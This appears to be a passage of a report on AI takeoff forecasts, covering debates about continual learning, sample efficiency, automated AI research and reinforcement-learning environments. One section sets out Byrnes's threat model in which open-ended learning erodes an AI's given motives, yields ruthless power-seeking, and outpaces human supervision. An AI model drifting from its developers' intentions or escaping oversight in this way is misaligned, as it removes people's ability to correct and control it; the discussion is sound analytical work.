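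Pope still thinks a fast takeoff could happen in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research until they contributed more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data, for instance by running biological experiments in a very fast cycle. He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, and the gains to be less general. People became good at so many things because science kept adding new areas to what each generation could learn from, and he expects an AI to need new data from each new area too.

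Byrnes agrees with much of this. He also thinks evolution is a poor model of AI training, and prefers to compare training with what a person learns in a lifetime. But he objects that Pope explains only how people spread ideas. Language models are already good at absorbing ideas from people. Byrnes thinks they could go far beyond human knowledge only by also selecting among ideas and building on the ones they kept. He thinks the human jump is still going on, and expects another 100,000 years to bring even more surprising changes than the last 100,000 did.

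Byrnes is harsher about Pope's second route, which seems to treat new data as the limit on what an AI could discover. On that view, one could measure how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its new datasets and training runs. Byrnes calls this "complete nonsense", because the data that would solve a problem is often already in published papers that nobody has analysed well. He says this happens all the time in his own work on neuroscience.

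Pope has the stronger argument about speed. The figure of 100,000 compares culture with evolution, which is extremely slow, and there is no reason to expect the same ratio between one AI training method and the next. But his account supports Byrnes on the other point. If Pope is right, people's abilities could take off without better brains once they had a way to keep what their brains had learned. A language model that loses its conclusions at the end of each session is in some ways like an animal whose learning dies with it, although the gain from keeping those conclusions would depend on how many were worth keeping.

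In the comments on Pope's essay, Byrnes proposed a fast takeoff scenario in which someone gets autonomous learning to work reliably in a language model. He cited AlphaZero as a precedent, since it was among the first systems of its type to work and became superhuman within days. A commenter replied that this only restated the usual argument for a sudden jump. Autonomous learning might start out much less efficient than training on human text and improve gradually. Developers would then have little use for it until they ran short of text, and nothing dramatic would happen when it first worked. This reply seems right. AlphaZero's rapid rise also depended on the perfect feedback that chess provides, and Byrnes's case is about fields that don't provide it.

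### Why motives would come under strain

Byrnes's scenario also bears on takeover, because he thinks open-ended learning would put pressure on whatever motives the developers had given the AI. The underlying argument, from Yudkowsky and Soares, is that false beliefs and bad plans in every field lead to failures that correct them, such as wrong predictions or collapsed bridges, but nothing comparable corrects a goal. An AI could therefore stay capable in situations unlike any in its training but no longer behave well.

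Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a minor god called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago. Ev wants each person to spread their genes as widely as possible. She cannot put that goal directly into their minds, so she gives them a brain that learns and a set of drives, such as an aversion to pain and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in the Africa of the time, where it works well, and then goes away.

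When Ev comes back in 2025, she finds ice cream, contraception and video games. People take drugs to suppress the hunger she carefully designed, and almost nobody offers their life savings to become a sperm donor. People have the same drives as before, but they have invented options that did not exist when Ev ran her tests.

People kept changing their own conditions, and so ended up in ones they were not suited to. When this happens to other animals, it is usually because the climate changes or a new species arrives. An AI with all three ingredients would also keep changing its own conditions. Each round of discovery would give it new things to do and new ways to think about what it was doing, so tests from before the process began would reveal little about its later behaviour.

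Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace think Ev should be fairly pleased, because people have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants might one day settle other planets. Byrnes answers that Ev is a fictional character, so anyone can give her whatever wishes they like. His point is that she would be surprised, and that AI developers might be too.

Byrnes attributes a stronger objection to Pope and to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. It is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly plague can still be firmly against making one. If an AI has learned what people want, its motives may already cover many actions it can't yet take. Developers can also watch their systems and step in, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes takes both points seriously, but he doubts whether an AI's obedience would survive repeated changes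 in how it understood the world, and whether people could keep up with many fast learners well enough to supervise them.

The story of Ev shows how motives could diverge from a designer's intentions, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to turn towards seizing power. Byrnes makes a separate argument for that, based on where an AI's abilities come from. A system that learns by imitating people picks up ordinary human habits along with human skills. A system that learns by trying things and keeping whatever works lacks this source of decency, and he expects it to be ruthless unless somebody finds a way to build in kindness. He thinks open-ended learning will have to be of the second type. He takes human beings as evidence that the problem can be solved, since he believes their brains also learn from results, and most people are not ruthless.

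### Why imitating a learner does not produce one

Language models train on text written by people, who learn continually. In 2026, Byrnes argued that a model could not pick up this ability from the text in the way that it picks up grammar.

His example uses a deep Q-network, a type of program introduced by DeepMind in 2013 that learns Atari games by trial and error. Developers train a network of the kind used in language models to predict such a program's next move as the program learns the game Breakout, from its first random moves through a million rounds of improvement. They then freeze the network's weights. He asks whether the frozen network, if it played on for ten million moves, would keep getting better and find strategies that it never saw in training, as the original program would.

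Byrnes is confident that the frozen network won't match the original learning program, which improves by changing its weights millions of times, with each change building on the ones before. The frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes without changing its own weights. With unlimited computing power, an ideal imitator could work out the program's learning rule and run it. A real network can't search through all possible learning rules, so it would produce only the closest imitation its structure allowed. In practice, the only way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it for that many steps, which means building an actual learner instead of an imitation of one.

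Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model may be able to imitate Joe both as he is today and as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes over that month, at least in a way that would extend to someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about.

One commenter objected that developers train present models with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Byrnes conceded that he had been a bit sloppy about this, but he believes imitation still provides most of the models' ability. In an interview, he cited research which found that when a model gives a correct answer after reinforcement learning, the earlier version could usually find the same answer within a thousand attempts. Picking one attempt out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, since $2^{10}$ is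 1,024. By his estimate, the original training on text supplies hundreds or thousands of bits. He added that researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best current methods, so this evidence could understate what reinforcement learning adds.

#### The missing linear algebra

In Byrnes's other thought experiment, a developer trains a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then puts several linear algebra textbooks into the model's input. Could the model answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, and go on to develop the subject further? Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not, though he notes that nobody has done the experiment.

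His reasoning depends on how these networks process text. The model produces one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and for each one it passes the input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use only what the layers below it have worked out, so the number of layers limits how many steps of thought can follow one another in a single pass. Each layer can do many things in parallel, but that doesn't help when one step has to come before another.

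Linear algebra has many ideas of this sort. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $\mathbf{v}$ that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses:

$$M\mathbf{v} = \lambda\mathbf{v}$$

To understand this line, a reader must already know what a matrix is and how to multiply a vector by one. A normal language model has those concepts in its weights and can use them starting in its lowest layers. The model in the experiment would have to rebuild them from the textbook every time it produced a word.

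A commenter replied that written reasoning removes this limit. When a model reasons in writing, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so the result of one pass is available to the first layers in the next. A model with 100 layers that wrote 1,000 words could carry out up to 100,000 steps in sequence. It might write a clear explanation of what a matrix is, which its early layers could then use whenever matrices came up. The stored results of earlier processing would serve the same purpose as changed weights in a learner like AlphaZero.

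Byrnes answered that such notes are only a longer textbook. The model reads them with the same weights as before, and must understand them well enough in a single pass to write the next useful word. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to it within one pass, then its own notes couldn't either. By contrast, when a student spends a few weeks on linear algebra, her brain changes as she works, and sentences that used to be gibberish start to make sense. If she could send her notes back to herself on the first day, they wouldn't save her much work, because her earlier self would still have to learn the subject.

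The commenter agreed that current models would fail the test, but thought it plausible that the right kind of text could exist for a future model. Reinforcement learning might train a model to write explanations that suited its own early layers, try several versions, and notice when one wasn't working. This could be messy and extremely inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra.

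Another participant found Byrnes's argument convincing, but asked what would happen if developers changed the network so that its first layer could read the last layer's output from the previous word. Complicated ideas could then pass from one step to the next without being put into words. The weights would no longer need to contain the new concepts, only a general procedure for learning them. This suggests that Byrnes's argument applies mostly to one network design, and gives much less reason to think that fixed weights could never support substantial learning during use.

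The most important reply to Byrnes for takeoff is that automating AI research may take little new learning of this kind, since the field already has well-developed concepts from statistics, deep learning and performance engineering. This is consistent with nearly everything he says. A model that could never teach itself linear algebra might still automate the research, and might then discover a way for AI systems to keep learning by updating their weights. Byrnes expects somebody to invent such a method eventually, and he says his argument is not meant to show that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

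### Copies that pool what they learn

Dwarkesh Patel shares Byrnes's view that current models are missing something important, but he expects the missing ability to produce gains in a different way. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) compares working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student plays until the first mistake. The teacher then sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student has to play from the notes, and nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

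Dwarkesh Patel thinks that once AI systems can learn on the job as people do, there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even if algorithms never improve again (quoted in Mowshowitz 2025, *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*). In this scenario, copies of one AI would work throughout the economy and might be able to merge what they learned into a single model. A human lawyer can't hand over twenty years of experience to a colleague, let alone to an engineer. If 100,000 copies each worked for a year, the model could draw on 100,000 years of experience, as much as 2,500 people gain in forty-year careers.

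Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes one way this could work, which came from a conversation with Millidge. Specialised agents do jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model, which trains on all of it in batches. Patel expects continual learning to be the main source of further improvement after human-level AI. He thinks scenarios in which AI systems write the code for their successors neglect continual learning.

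Open-ended learning is enough in this scenario, even if neither the learning method nor the design of the AI improves. Patel's explosion isn't an intelligence explosion in this report's sense, because the systems don't build better AI. The feedback comes from employment, since a model that has learned more is useful in more jobs, and having more jobs lets it learn more. The explosion requires a learner about as good as a person, a great many copies of it, and a way to merge their knowledge.

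It is less clear how far this would go. A system that combined the working knowledge of every profession would already know far more than any person. To go beyond that combined knowledge, it would also have to make discoveries, so Byrnes's three ingredients become relevant again. Merging also has its own difficulties. When a commenter suggested that a million copies could each gather a week of experience for training the next model, Byrnes worried that the model would also train on its own mistakes, become more confident in them, and get worse with every round. The commenter had in mind a more selective process, in which experiments and human reviewers would check the training data. That might well work, but the speed of the process would then depend on the speed of the checks.

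Patel doesn't expect an abrupt change. He thinks AI companies will make partial progress on continual learning at first, and that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. He expects rivals to copy any breakthrough soon, which would keep any one company from getting far ahead. He also expects diminishing returns from adding more copies of an AI. The first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot, but the millionth would seldom see anything important that the others had missed. He suggests the gains might follow a power law. For example, if the knowledge gained grew with the square root of the number of copies, going from a thousand copies to a million would multiply that knowledge by about 32 instead of 1,000.

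Some people who expect a fast takeoff think that automated AI researchers will invent such a learner. Patel finds this "super implausible", because those researchers would have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century, and do it without children's basic ability to learn. But as Fodor's chess example suggests, a designer doesn't always need the ability they are trying to build. Patel's objection is much stronger if inventing a new learning method means forming and building on concepts that nobody had when the automated researchers' training ended, which Byrnes says frozen models can't do.

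Others think current AI is closer to open-ended learning. In replies that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that reinforcement learning could work much as people's learning on the job does. Current AI systems are worse than people at judging whether they have done something well, and they learn less from each attempt, but he regards these as differences of degree that are already shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, agrees with much of what Patel says about current models and differs mainly on when flexible learning on the job will arrive. Patel gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2032. Kokotajlo gave it the same chance by the end of 2028 because he expects superhuman AI coders to speed up the research that produces it.

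## The view that automated AI research comes first

In a September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at Forethought, describes a software intelligence explosion that starts with AI systems that learn poorly and ends with systems that learn at least as well as people. On this view, skill at AI research is enough to start the explosion, and better learning is one of its results. Dwarkesh Patel thought in 2025 that automated researchers who lacked a child's ability to learn were very unlikely to be able to invent a system that had it, but Davidson expects roughly that to happen.

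### Davidson's three phases

In Davidson's first phase, scaling, companies carry on much as they do now, with bigger training runs and more practice tasks, until AI matches people at AI research. The next phase, the software intelligence explosion, takes place inside a data centre. Ability at AI research rises sharply, while ability at jobs far removed from research may rise much more slowly. In the last phase, broad deployment, AI systems become expert in thousands of jobs by learning from data about each one. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries they would learn to do most of the work within a year of the explosion. He expects the phases to overlap.

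The explosion starts at what Davidson calls AI-human parity, the point where a company's AI systems alone could match the output of its human researchers working without any AI developed after 2020. Because people and AI have different strengths, together they might supply ten times as much research labour as either would alone. If labour accounts for about half of software progress and computation for the other half, software would then improve about three times as fast ($10^{0.5}$). AI progress as a whole would be only about twice as fast, because chip supply would grow no faster than before. He stresses that these numbers are very rough.

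AI systems at parity would still differ from human researchers. They would be far more numerous, faster and better read, but they would need far more data to learn and would apply what they learned less well to new situations. Today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person takes in over a lifetime, and Davidson expects much of this weakness to remain at parity.

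Davidson argues that AI could reach parity without learning as efficiently as people, even though some parts of AI research leave very little data to learn from. He says people would go on doing those parts. Without them, the AI systems would get by with constant checking, a great many tests and very long periods of thought. This would hold them back badly, but their other advantages would make up for it. His threshold is therefore for overall performance, and a system can reach it despite serious weaknesses.

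### Why AI research suits current training

Suppose a company's AI systems are bad at choosing which experiment to run next. The company has a complete record of the experiments they chose and the results, because the work happened on its own computers. It can have AI systems think for a long time about the best choice and train the next model on their conclusions. It can also write tests and marking schemes, or build reinforcement learning environments that reward good choices. Its researchers can help with all of this until AI is clearly better at the work than they are. A company that sells AI to hospitals lacks these advantages because it seldom sees what went wrong and employs few doctors.

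Much of AI research is also easy to check. Researchers can test whether a program runs and whether a change to a training method lowers the error. As Transformer explains, checking an answer is usually easier than finding one, so AI systems can produce many problems and train on the solutions that pass.

Even so, Davidson thinks that a shortage of data might significantly delay the first phase. There is plenty of code to train on, but there are few records of good research taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. What a model learns in one reinforcement learning environment still carries over only to a limited extent to other tasks, so companies might have to build environments for most parts of a varied job. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human experts. For example,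 to train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, he needs people who are very good at such attacks, and few are available to hire.

### The paradigm tax

Davidson expects two further difficulties once the explosion is under way. He calls one the paradigm tax. When AI first matches people at AI research, much of its skill will come from human writing about present methods. Models learned about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it in different ways, and the 2017 paper that introduced it would not have been enough alone.

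If AI systems invent something as important as the transformer, they will have no existing writing about it to learn from. The same would be true of new programming languages and new ways of organising research, which would also make older practice environments less useful. The systems might therefore be worse than people at using techniques they had just invented, even if they matched people at the ones they inherited. Davidson notes that stumbling on an idea is easier than understanding it deeply, and that people now understand general relativity far better than Einstein did in 1917.

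If the AI systems wrote up their inventions and added the papers to the next model's training data, a model that learns poorly still could not pick up a technique from a handful of papers, as a person could. The systems would have to generate many varied examples of the technique in use, a step that today's research doesn't need. Models also often learn less from text written by AI than from text written by people. A company could avoid the extra work by staying with familiar techniques, but it would then lose any benefits of the new ones.

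Davidson thinks companies could pay the tax by improving how their models learn, and he sees four ways to do this:

- They could find training methods that need less data, although Davidson is unsure whether training from scratch will get to human efficiency.
- They could improve in-context learning, which already needs far fewer examples than training does. He thinks this would require models to keep a running store of "thoughts" that they do not have to put into words.
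- Models could generate practice material from a small amount of real data, so that each real example went further.
- If the present approach to AI turned out to have a hard limit, a very large number of AI researchers could search for a different one in parallel.

In Davidson's account, the explosion starts without better learning, but the systems need it more as they move further from what people have written. He thinks they would eventually master new methods faster than people do. The reason, which Forethought credits in its footnotes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that no person can have ten years' experience of a technique invented last week, while thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once and share the results.

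One reader of the essay suspected that AI would need sample-efficient learning sooner. Research taste goes out of date as a field moves, so a researcher must keep rebuilding it from the few results available on the newest methods. If so, AI might not be able to speed up its own progress on a fixed stock of chips until it learned about as efficiently as people. This objection is serious because taste is already the part of AI research with the least data. The AI systems could make up for slow learning by running many more small experiments on each new method, but only as far as their computing power allowed.

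### Data beyond the best human work

The other cost concerns the quality of training data. Companies have been improving it by drawing on what people already know or have built. They filter out bad text and pay experts to show how a job is done. OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models for its systems to learn from. The start-up Mechanize creates tasks in which an AI has to reproduce complex existing software.

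All of these methods bring data closer to what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling, roughly the best data that anyone could easily derive from human experts and their work. Filtering can't raise data above this ceiling because it only selects from existing demonstrations. To go beyond the ceiling, AI systems would have to use scarce computing power to work out better examples than they had ever seen, and they would need tasks that taught them to write better software than any that exists.

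Davidson is confident that this is possible, because people already set problems whose solutions they can check but can't find themselves. An AI that solves one produces data from above the ceiling. AI systems solved hard mathematical problems in 2026, which supports his argument for a field with reliable checks. He also points out that data quality in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

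Even so, past progress may be a poor guide here. Davidson accepts that better data may account for a large share of the efficiency gains that his forecasts extrapolate. If companies got that data by extracting what people already knew, they would have used up that knowledge by the time the explosion began.

### When a handicap would stop the acceleration

Davidson claims that each of these obstacles would slow the explosion but not stop it from accelerating. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from the human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a shortage of data makes every step take 50% longer, the first step takes six months and the second takes a month and a half, so the second is still four times as fast as the first.

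The reasoning is correct if the handicap stays the same. Let each step take a fraction $a$ of the time of the one before, and let a handicap multiply the time of step $n$ by $h_n$. Each step's time as a fraction of the last one's is then

$$a \times \frac{h_{n+1}}{h_n}$$

Progress accelerates as long as this is below 1. A constant handicap cancels out of the fraction, however large it is, so only a growing one can stop the acceleration. In Davidson's example $a$ is ¼, so the handicap would have to quadruple at each step, which seems unlikely. But his numbers are only illustrative. If each step took 80% as long as the last, a handicap that grew by 25% a step would be enough. For example, a constant handicap that multiplied the length of every step by 1.5 would turn steps of 10, 8 and 6.4 months into steps of 15, 12 and 9.6 months, which still get shorter. If the multiplier started at 1.5 and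 grew by 30% at each step, they would take about 15, 15.6 and 16.2 months.

The paradigm tax would probably grow at first. When AI systems have replaced a tenth of the techniques in use, most of the human writing still applies, but when they have replaced half, much less of it does. The tax would stop growing once none of the human writing applied. Each new paradigm after that would start with the same disadvantage as the last, or with none if learning had improved enough by then. Progress might slow for a period in the middle, and outside observers could easily mistake this for the end of the explosion.

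It is harder to see a limit to the resources needed to make data beyond the human ceiling. Davidson argues that the lack of human data makes each step harder, but that this doesn't apply more to the second step than to the first. That is plausible for work that a program can check, but less plausible for a research idea whose value shows only in a large training run. Better research may need longer tests that use more computing power, and the computing power available for them hardly grows in a software explosion. However, each generation of AI would also be better at designing tests. Neither Davidson nor anyone else cited here has measurements of how these two effects compare.

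The handicap could even shrink. If data gets steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, then this growing difficulty has already slowed recent progress. Past the ceiling, the difficulty would stop increasing, and progress would speed up more than past trends suggest. Davidson thinks this is less likely than a single drop in speed. He would be surprised if the two obstacles made the explosion take more than twice as long. He thinks a shortage of computing power is a more serious threat to the acceleration itself.

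### Learning in *AI 2027* and the later forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes the same order of events in detail. By early 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain has thousands of copies of a system called Agent-2 doing research. In March they make two breakthroughs. The first is a memory that does not depend on words. When a language model reasons in writing, each word or piece of a word carries about 17 bits of information from one step to the next. Feeding the network's internal state back into its early layers could carry over 1,000 times as much. A participant in the debate about Byrnes's linear algebra example suggested a change of this kind. The second breakthrough is a more efficient way to learn from long reasoning. The company lets a model use a lot of computation on a problem, keeps the best results, trains a new model to reach them directly, and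 repeats the process. AlphaZero's search and training worked on the same principle.

The result, Agent-3, is a superhuman programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as before, because experiments take time and the copies still lack research taste. Taste is hard to train when data is scarce and results come late, so OpenBrain has the copies build environments that teach it.

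In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses people at AI research before it surpasses them at learning. In September, Agent-3's research leads to Agent-4, which learns more from each piece of data and generalises further. Each copy of Agent-4 is already better at AI research than any person, although it is about 4,000 times less efficient than the human brain in its use of computation. That is a great improvement on earlier models, but the figure measures computational efficiency, not sample efficiency. The next system, Agent-5, has "superhuman learning abilities" by November, in a passage that Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes. The learning method is never fixed for long, though, since memory and training also improve in March.

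Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) were less certain of this order in *Takeoff Forecast*, the forecast behind the story. They gave a 30% chance that the step from superhuman programmer to superhuman researcher would pose a scientific problem that more practice tasks alone could not solve. One of their two examples was that research might require data-efficient learning even if engineering did not. They guessed that people would take about five years to overcome such a barrier, and that superhuman programmers would make the research about five times as fast, cutting the time to about a year. If these programmers and human scientists could find a better learning method together, needing one before full automation would delay the takeoff but not prevent it.

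The AI Futures Project's next model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), tracks coding ability and research taste but does not treat learning as a separate quantity. In the model, takeoff is fast if research taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland moved his own median date for full automation of coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, partly because data might not keep up. Daniel Kokotajlo was unimpressed by most claims about what present methods cannot do, but two limitations seemed especially plausible to him, continual learning and data efficiency.

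By November 2026 these doubts had much less influence on the group's dates. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Its biggest single reason is an estimate by the evaluation group METR of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its methods extend trends in research taste, in the extra output that staff report and in the share of research that AI carries out, but not in sample efficiency. This is a reasonable way to predict the next year, because those trends would already reflect any slowdown in research caused by poor learning. It would miss an obstacle that appears only when AI systems move beyond human methods, which is when Davidson expects the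 paradigm tax to apply.

### Patel's change of mind

In June 2026, Patel still doubted that training had become much more sample-efficient. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared AI's abilities to a galaxy held together by "an unimaginably massive black hole of data". Five months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted superintelligence by 2030. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects these automated researchers to make so much progress in one year that AI would soon equal the best experts in every field.

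Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there was very little evidence that AI could ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without either ability.

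He thinks this matters even more for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so a new concept is often more valuable to them than the answer to a particular question. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model more capable, and they don't mind if nobody can explain why. Deep learning has advanced for fifteen years with little new theory. A system that tries one well-defined idea after another, and connects results from neighbouring fields, might therefore make a lot of progress.

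Patel's example is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew about attention, the mechanism at its centre. This suggests that a major advance can come from combining known parts. But capable researchers had these parts for two years before anyone combined them, so having the parts is evidently not enough. A system that runs continuously might try far more combinations, but it would still need to test each one or judge which were promising.

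In a video later that month, Patel discussed several of the many objections readers had sent him. One reader, who used AI at work every day, saw nothing like the progress he described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could not edit his videos. But he claims that models that got better at AI research would make later models better at everything else, much as GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly every task. He imagines automated researchers making as much progress in a year as the field made between those two models.

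Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a score requires someone to define it, and that most of the work in building general AI is turning vague aims into scores a system can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that good measures exist, such as a model's error in predicting text it has never seen. Others, which don't depend on any particular kind of AI, include how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and whether it could work out general relativity from texts written before 1700.

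The video game test measures sample efficiency. If a company can score how well a system learns, automated researchers can try to raise that score like any other, even if they are poor learners themselves. This is the best answer to Patel's own doubts from 2025. It doesn't remove Wu's difficulty, because a system could become very good at picking up new games without learning a new job any faster. Researchers would need many different tests, and a separate training run for each serious attempt at a new way of learning.

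Patel also had to explain where the training data would come from. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in training on text than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. AI researchers can do this work without being experts in anything else, so automated AI researchers presumably could too. The finding fits Davidson's first phase well but gives less support to his second, because filtering is one of the methods that stop helping at the human ceiling. The comparison also leaves out the practice environments for which companies now pay experts.

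### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI is transforming how people build AI but doesn't expect an explosion. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), he breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions: that models can keep improving themselves, that each improvement leads to a bigger one, and that the process doesn't waste a growing share of the effort. He doubts all three and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

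He thinks that AI systems are good at improving one number at a time, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together. In refining a trained model, he puts more than 90% of the difficulty in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, which tried to automate the design of neural networks, but AutoML never changed his job.

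Adding more AI systems also brings smaller and smaller returns. Lambert uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a share $p$ of a job can go to $N$ workers at once and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

When 90% of the work can run in parallel, ten workers make it about 5 times as fast, 1,000 workers make it about 9.9 times as fast, and no number can make it more than 10 times as fast. Lambert writes that a researcher gains a great deal from three or four AI assistants, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to produce the same ideas. The company's leaders would still decide which projects got billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

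Some of these frictions would weaken as automation advanced. The person who can't think of 300 tasks is a bottleneck only while a person has to assign them, and Lambert's reply that the AI systems would soon have the same trouble is a guess about their research taste. Supporters of a fast takeoff also allow for a good deal of friction. In *AI 2027*, an enormous workforce of programmers makes progress only four times as fast. Such friction slows every step, but as with Davidson's constant handicap, each step could still take less time than the one before.

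Lambert's case is stronger where he argues that the friction grows. He cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Training a leading model is already extremely complicated and is becoming more so. If the complexity grows faster than AI systems' ability to handle it, progress stops accelerating even if they do all the work. Lambert supports this with his experience of building models, which is relevant to how hard the work is now but less relevant to how quickly the difficulty would rise for researchers much more capable than people.

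By October 2026, Lambert found it reasonable to predict that AI would take over research on training from text within two or three years, or at least the choice of network design and data for current kinds of models (*I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, 2026). He also expected AI systems to become superhuman at engineering for large groups of chips. He expected them to make experiments much easier, but did not think they would make the models "dramatically different in nature". He and Davidson could therefore both be right about the next two years and still disagree about whether a takeoff would follow.

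### Who would invent the better learner?

They disagree about whether automated researchers would find a new way to learn. Lambert expects AI to become extremely good at improving existing methods step by step, but worries that this will not produce continual learning or any other change of paradigm. Reed shares this doubt, and told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms than at its other work. He thinks AI research consists of many skills that people learn by doing, including taste and coordinating dozens of projects. He also thinks much of the knowledge it requires is in researchers' heads or depends on studies that nobody has run.

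In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), three AI researchers discussed in September 2026 why there might still be no superintelligence in 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, thought that each new model might catch up with people in some areas but still be held back by poor judgement and an inability to check its own work. Beren Millidge described a future, which he considered unlikely, in which AI did well at everything people put into a test but never generalised beyond it or solved continual learning. Charlie O'Neill of the company Baseten thought much depended on how far the current combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

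Davidson answers such doubts by arguing that AI companies would be searching for something they know is possible, because undirected evolution has already produced an efficient learner in the human brain. The companies would also have a strong incentive to find an efficient learning method, a great many automated researchers, and ways to measure whether a new method needed less data. These are advantages over an ordinary search for a new paradigm, in which nobody knows whether there is one to find. The search could end with a method as efficient as a person's, since that would eliminate the paradigm tax and Davidson's account does not need learning to keep improving afterwards.

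However, the explosion has to last long enough for AI systems to find the new learner. If they first used up the easy improvements to present methods, as Lambert expects, progress would already be slowing when they had to find it. Many copies could propose candidates at once, but a method that looks good in a small experiment may fail in a large one, so the computing power available for large experiments would limit how many candidates they could properly test.

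## The view that most abilities need practice in the world

Automated research might make AI far better at AI research but leave it a poor lawyer, factory manager or diplomat. Tom Reed expects this because he thinks systems get good at things by practising them, and AI companies can offer practice at only a small part of the work people do.

### How a model learns one task

Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he describes an environment for corporate law. A lawyer from a leading firm writes a scenario based on a real project and outlines the emails, messages and files that would go with it. AI models help fill these in, and Mercor loads them into copies of ordinary office software. The lawyer then sets a task, such as working out how much an oil tanker company could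 owe under a particular law, and lists what a good answer must contain.

Training then runs in a cycle:

1. The model attempts the task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a program or another AI model that applies the lawyer's list.
3. Training compares each score with the average for the group. It then shifts the weights so that the better attempts become more likely and the worse ones less likely.
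4. The cycle starts again with the adjusted model, on this task or another.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, give the comparison in the third step as a formula. If $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and there are $n$ attempts, then

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

The number $A_i$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. If 2 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.125, so each success gets 0.875 and each failure gets −0.125. If all 16 fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

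So this kind of training can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several said that a model should start with a success rate of at least 2–3% on a task. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is only 0.6%, and nearly all the computation goes to waste.

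When a model never succeeds at a task, developers can train it on an expert's worked example, or show it part of a solution and let it finish. Qu and colleagues took the second approach with hard mathematics problems. Their model learned to build on the opening lines of human solutions, and some of what it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint. On a set of hard problems, it solved 10% more than a model with ordinary training.

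A very small amount of guidance can greatly improve what a program learns. In a simulation in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026), ordinary training reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0% on hard ones. Adding guidance raised accuracy on the hard problems to 99.5%, even though the program accepted only about seven guided answers per run on average. The simulation was designed to make this possible by having the same few difficult decisions come up in many problems.

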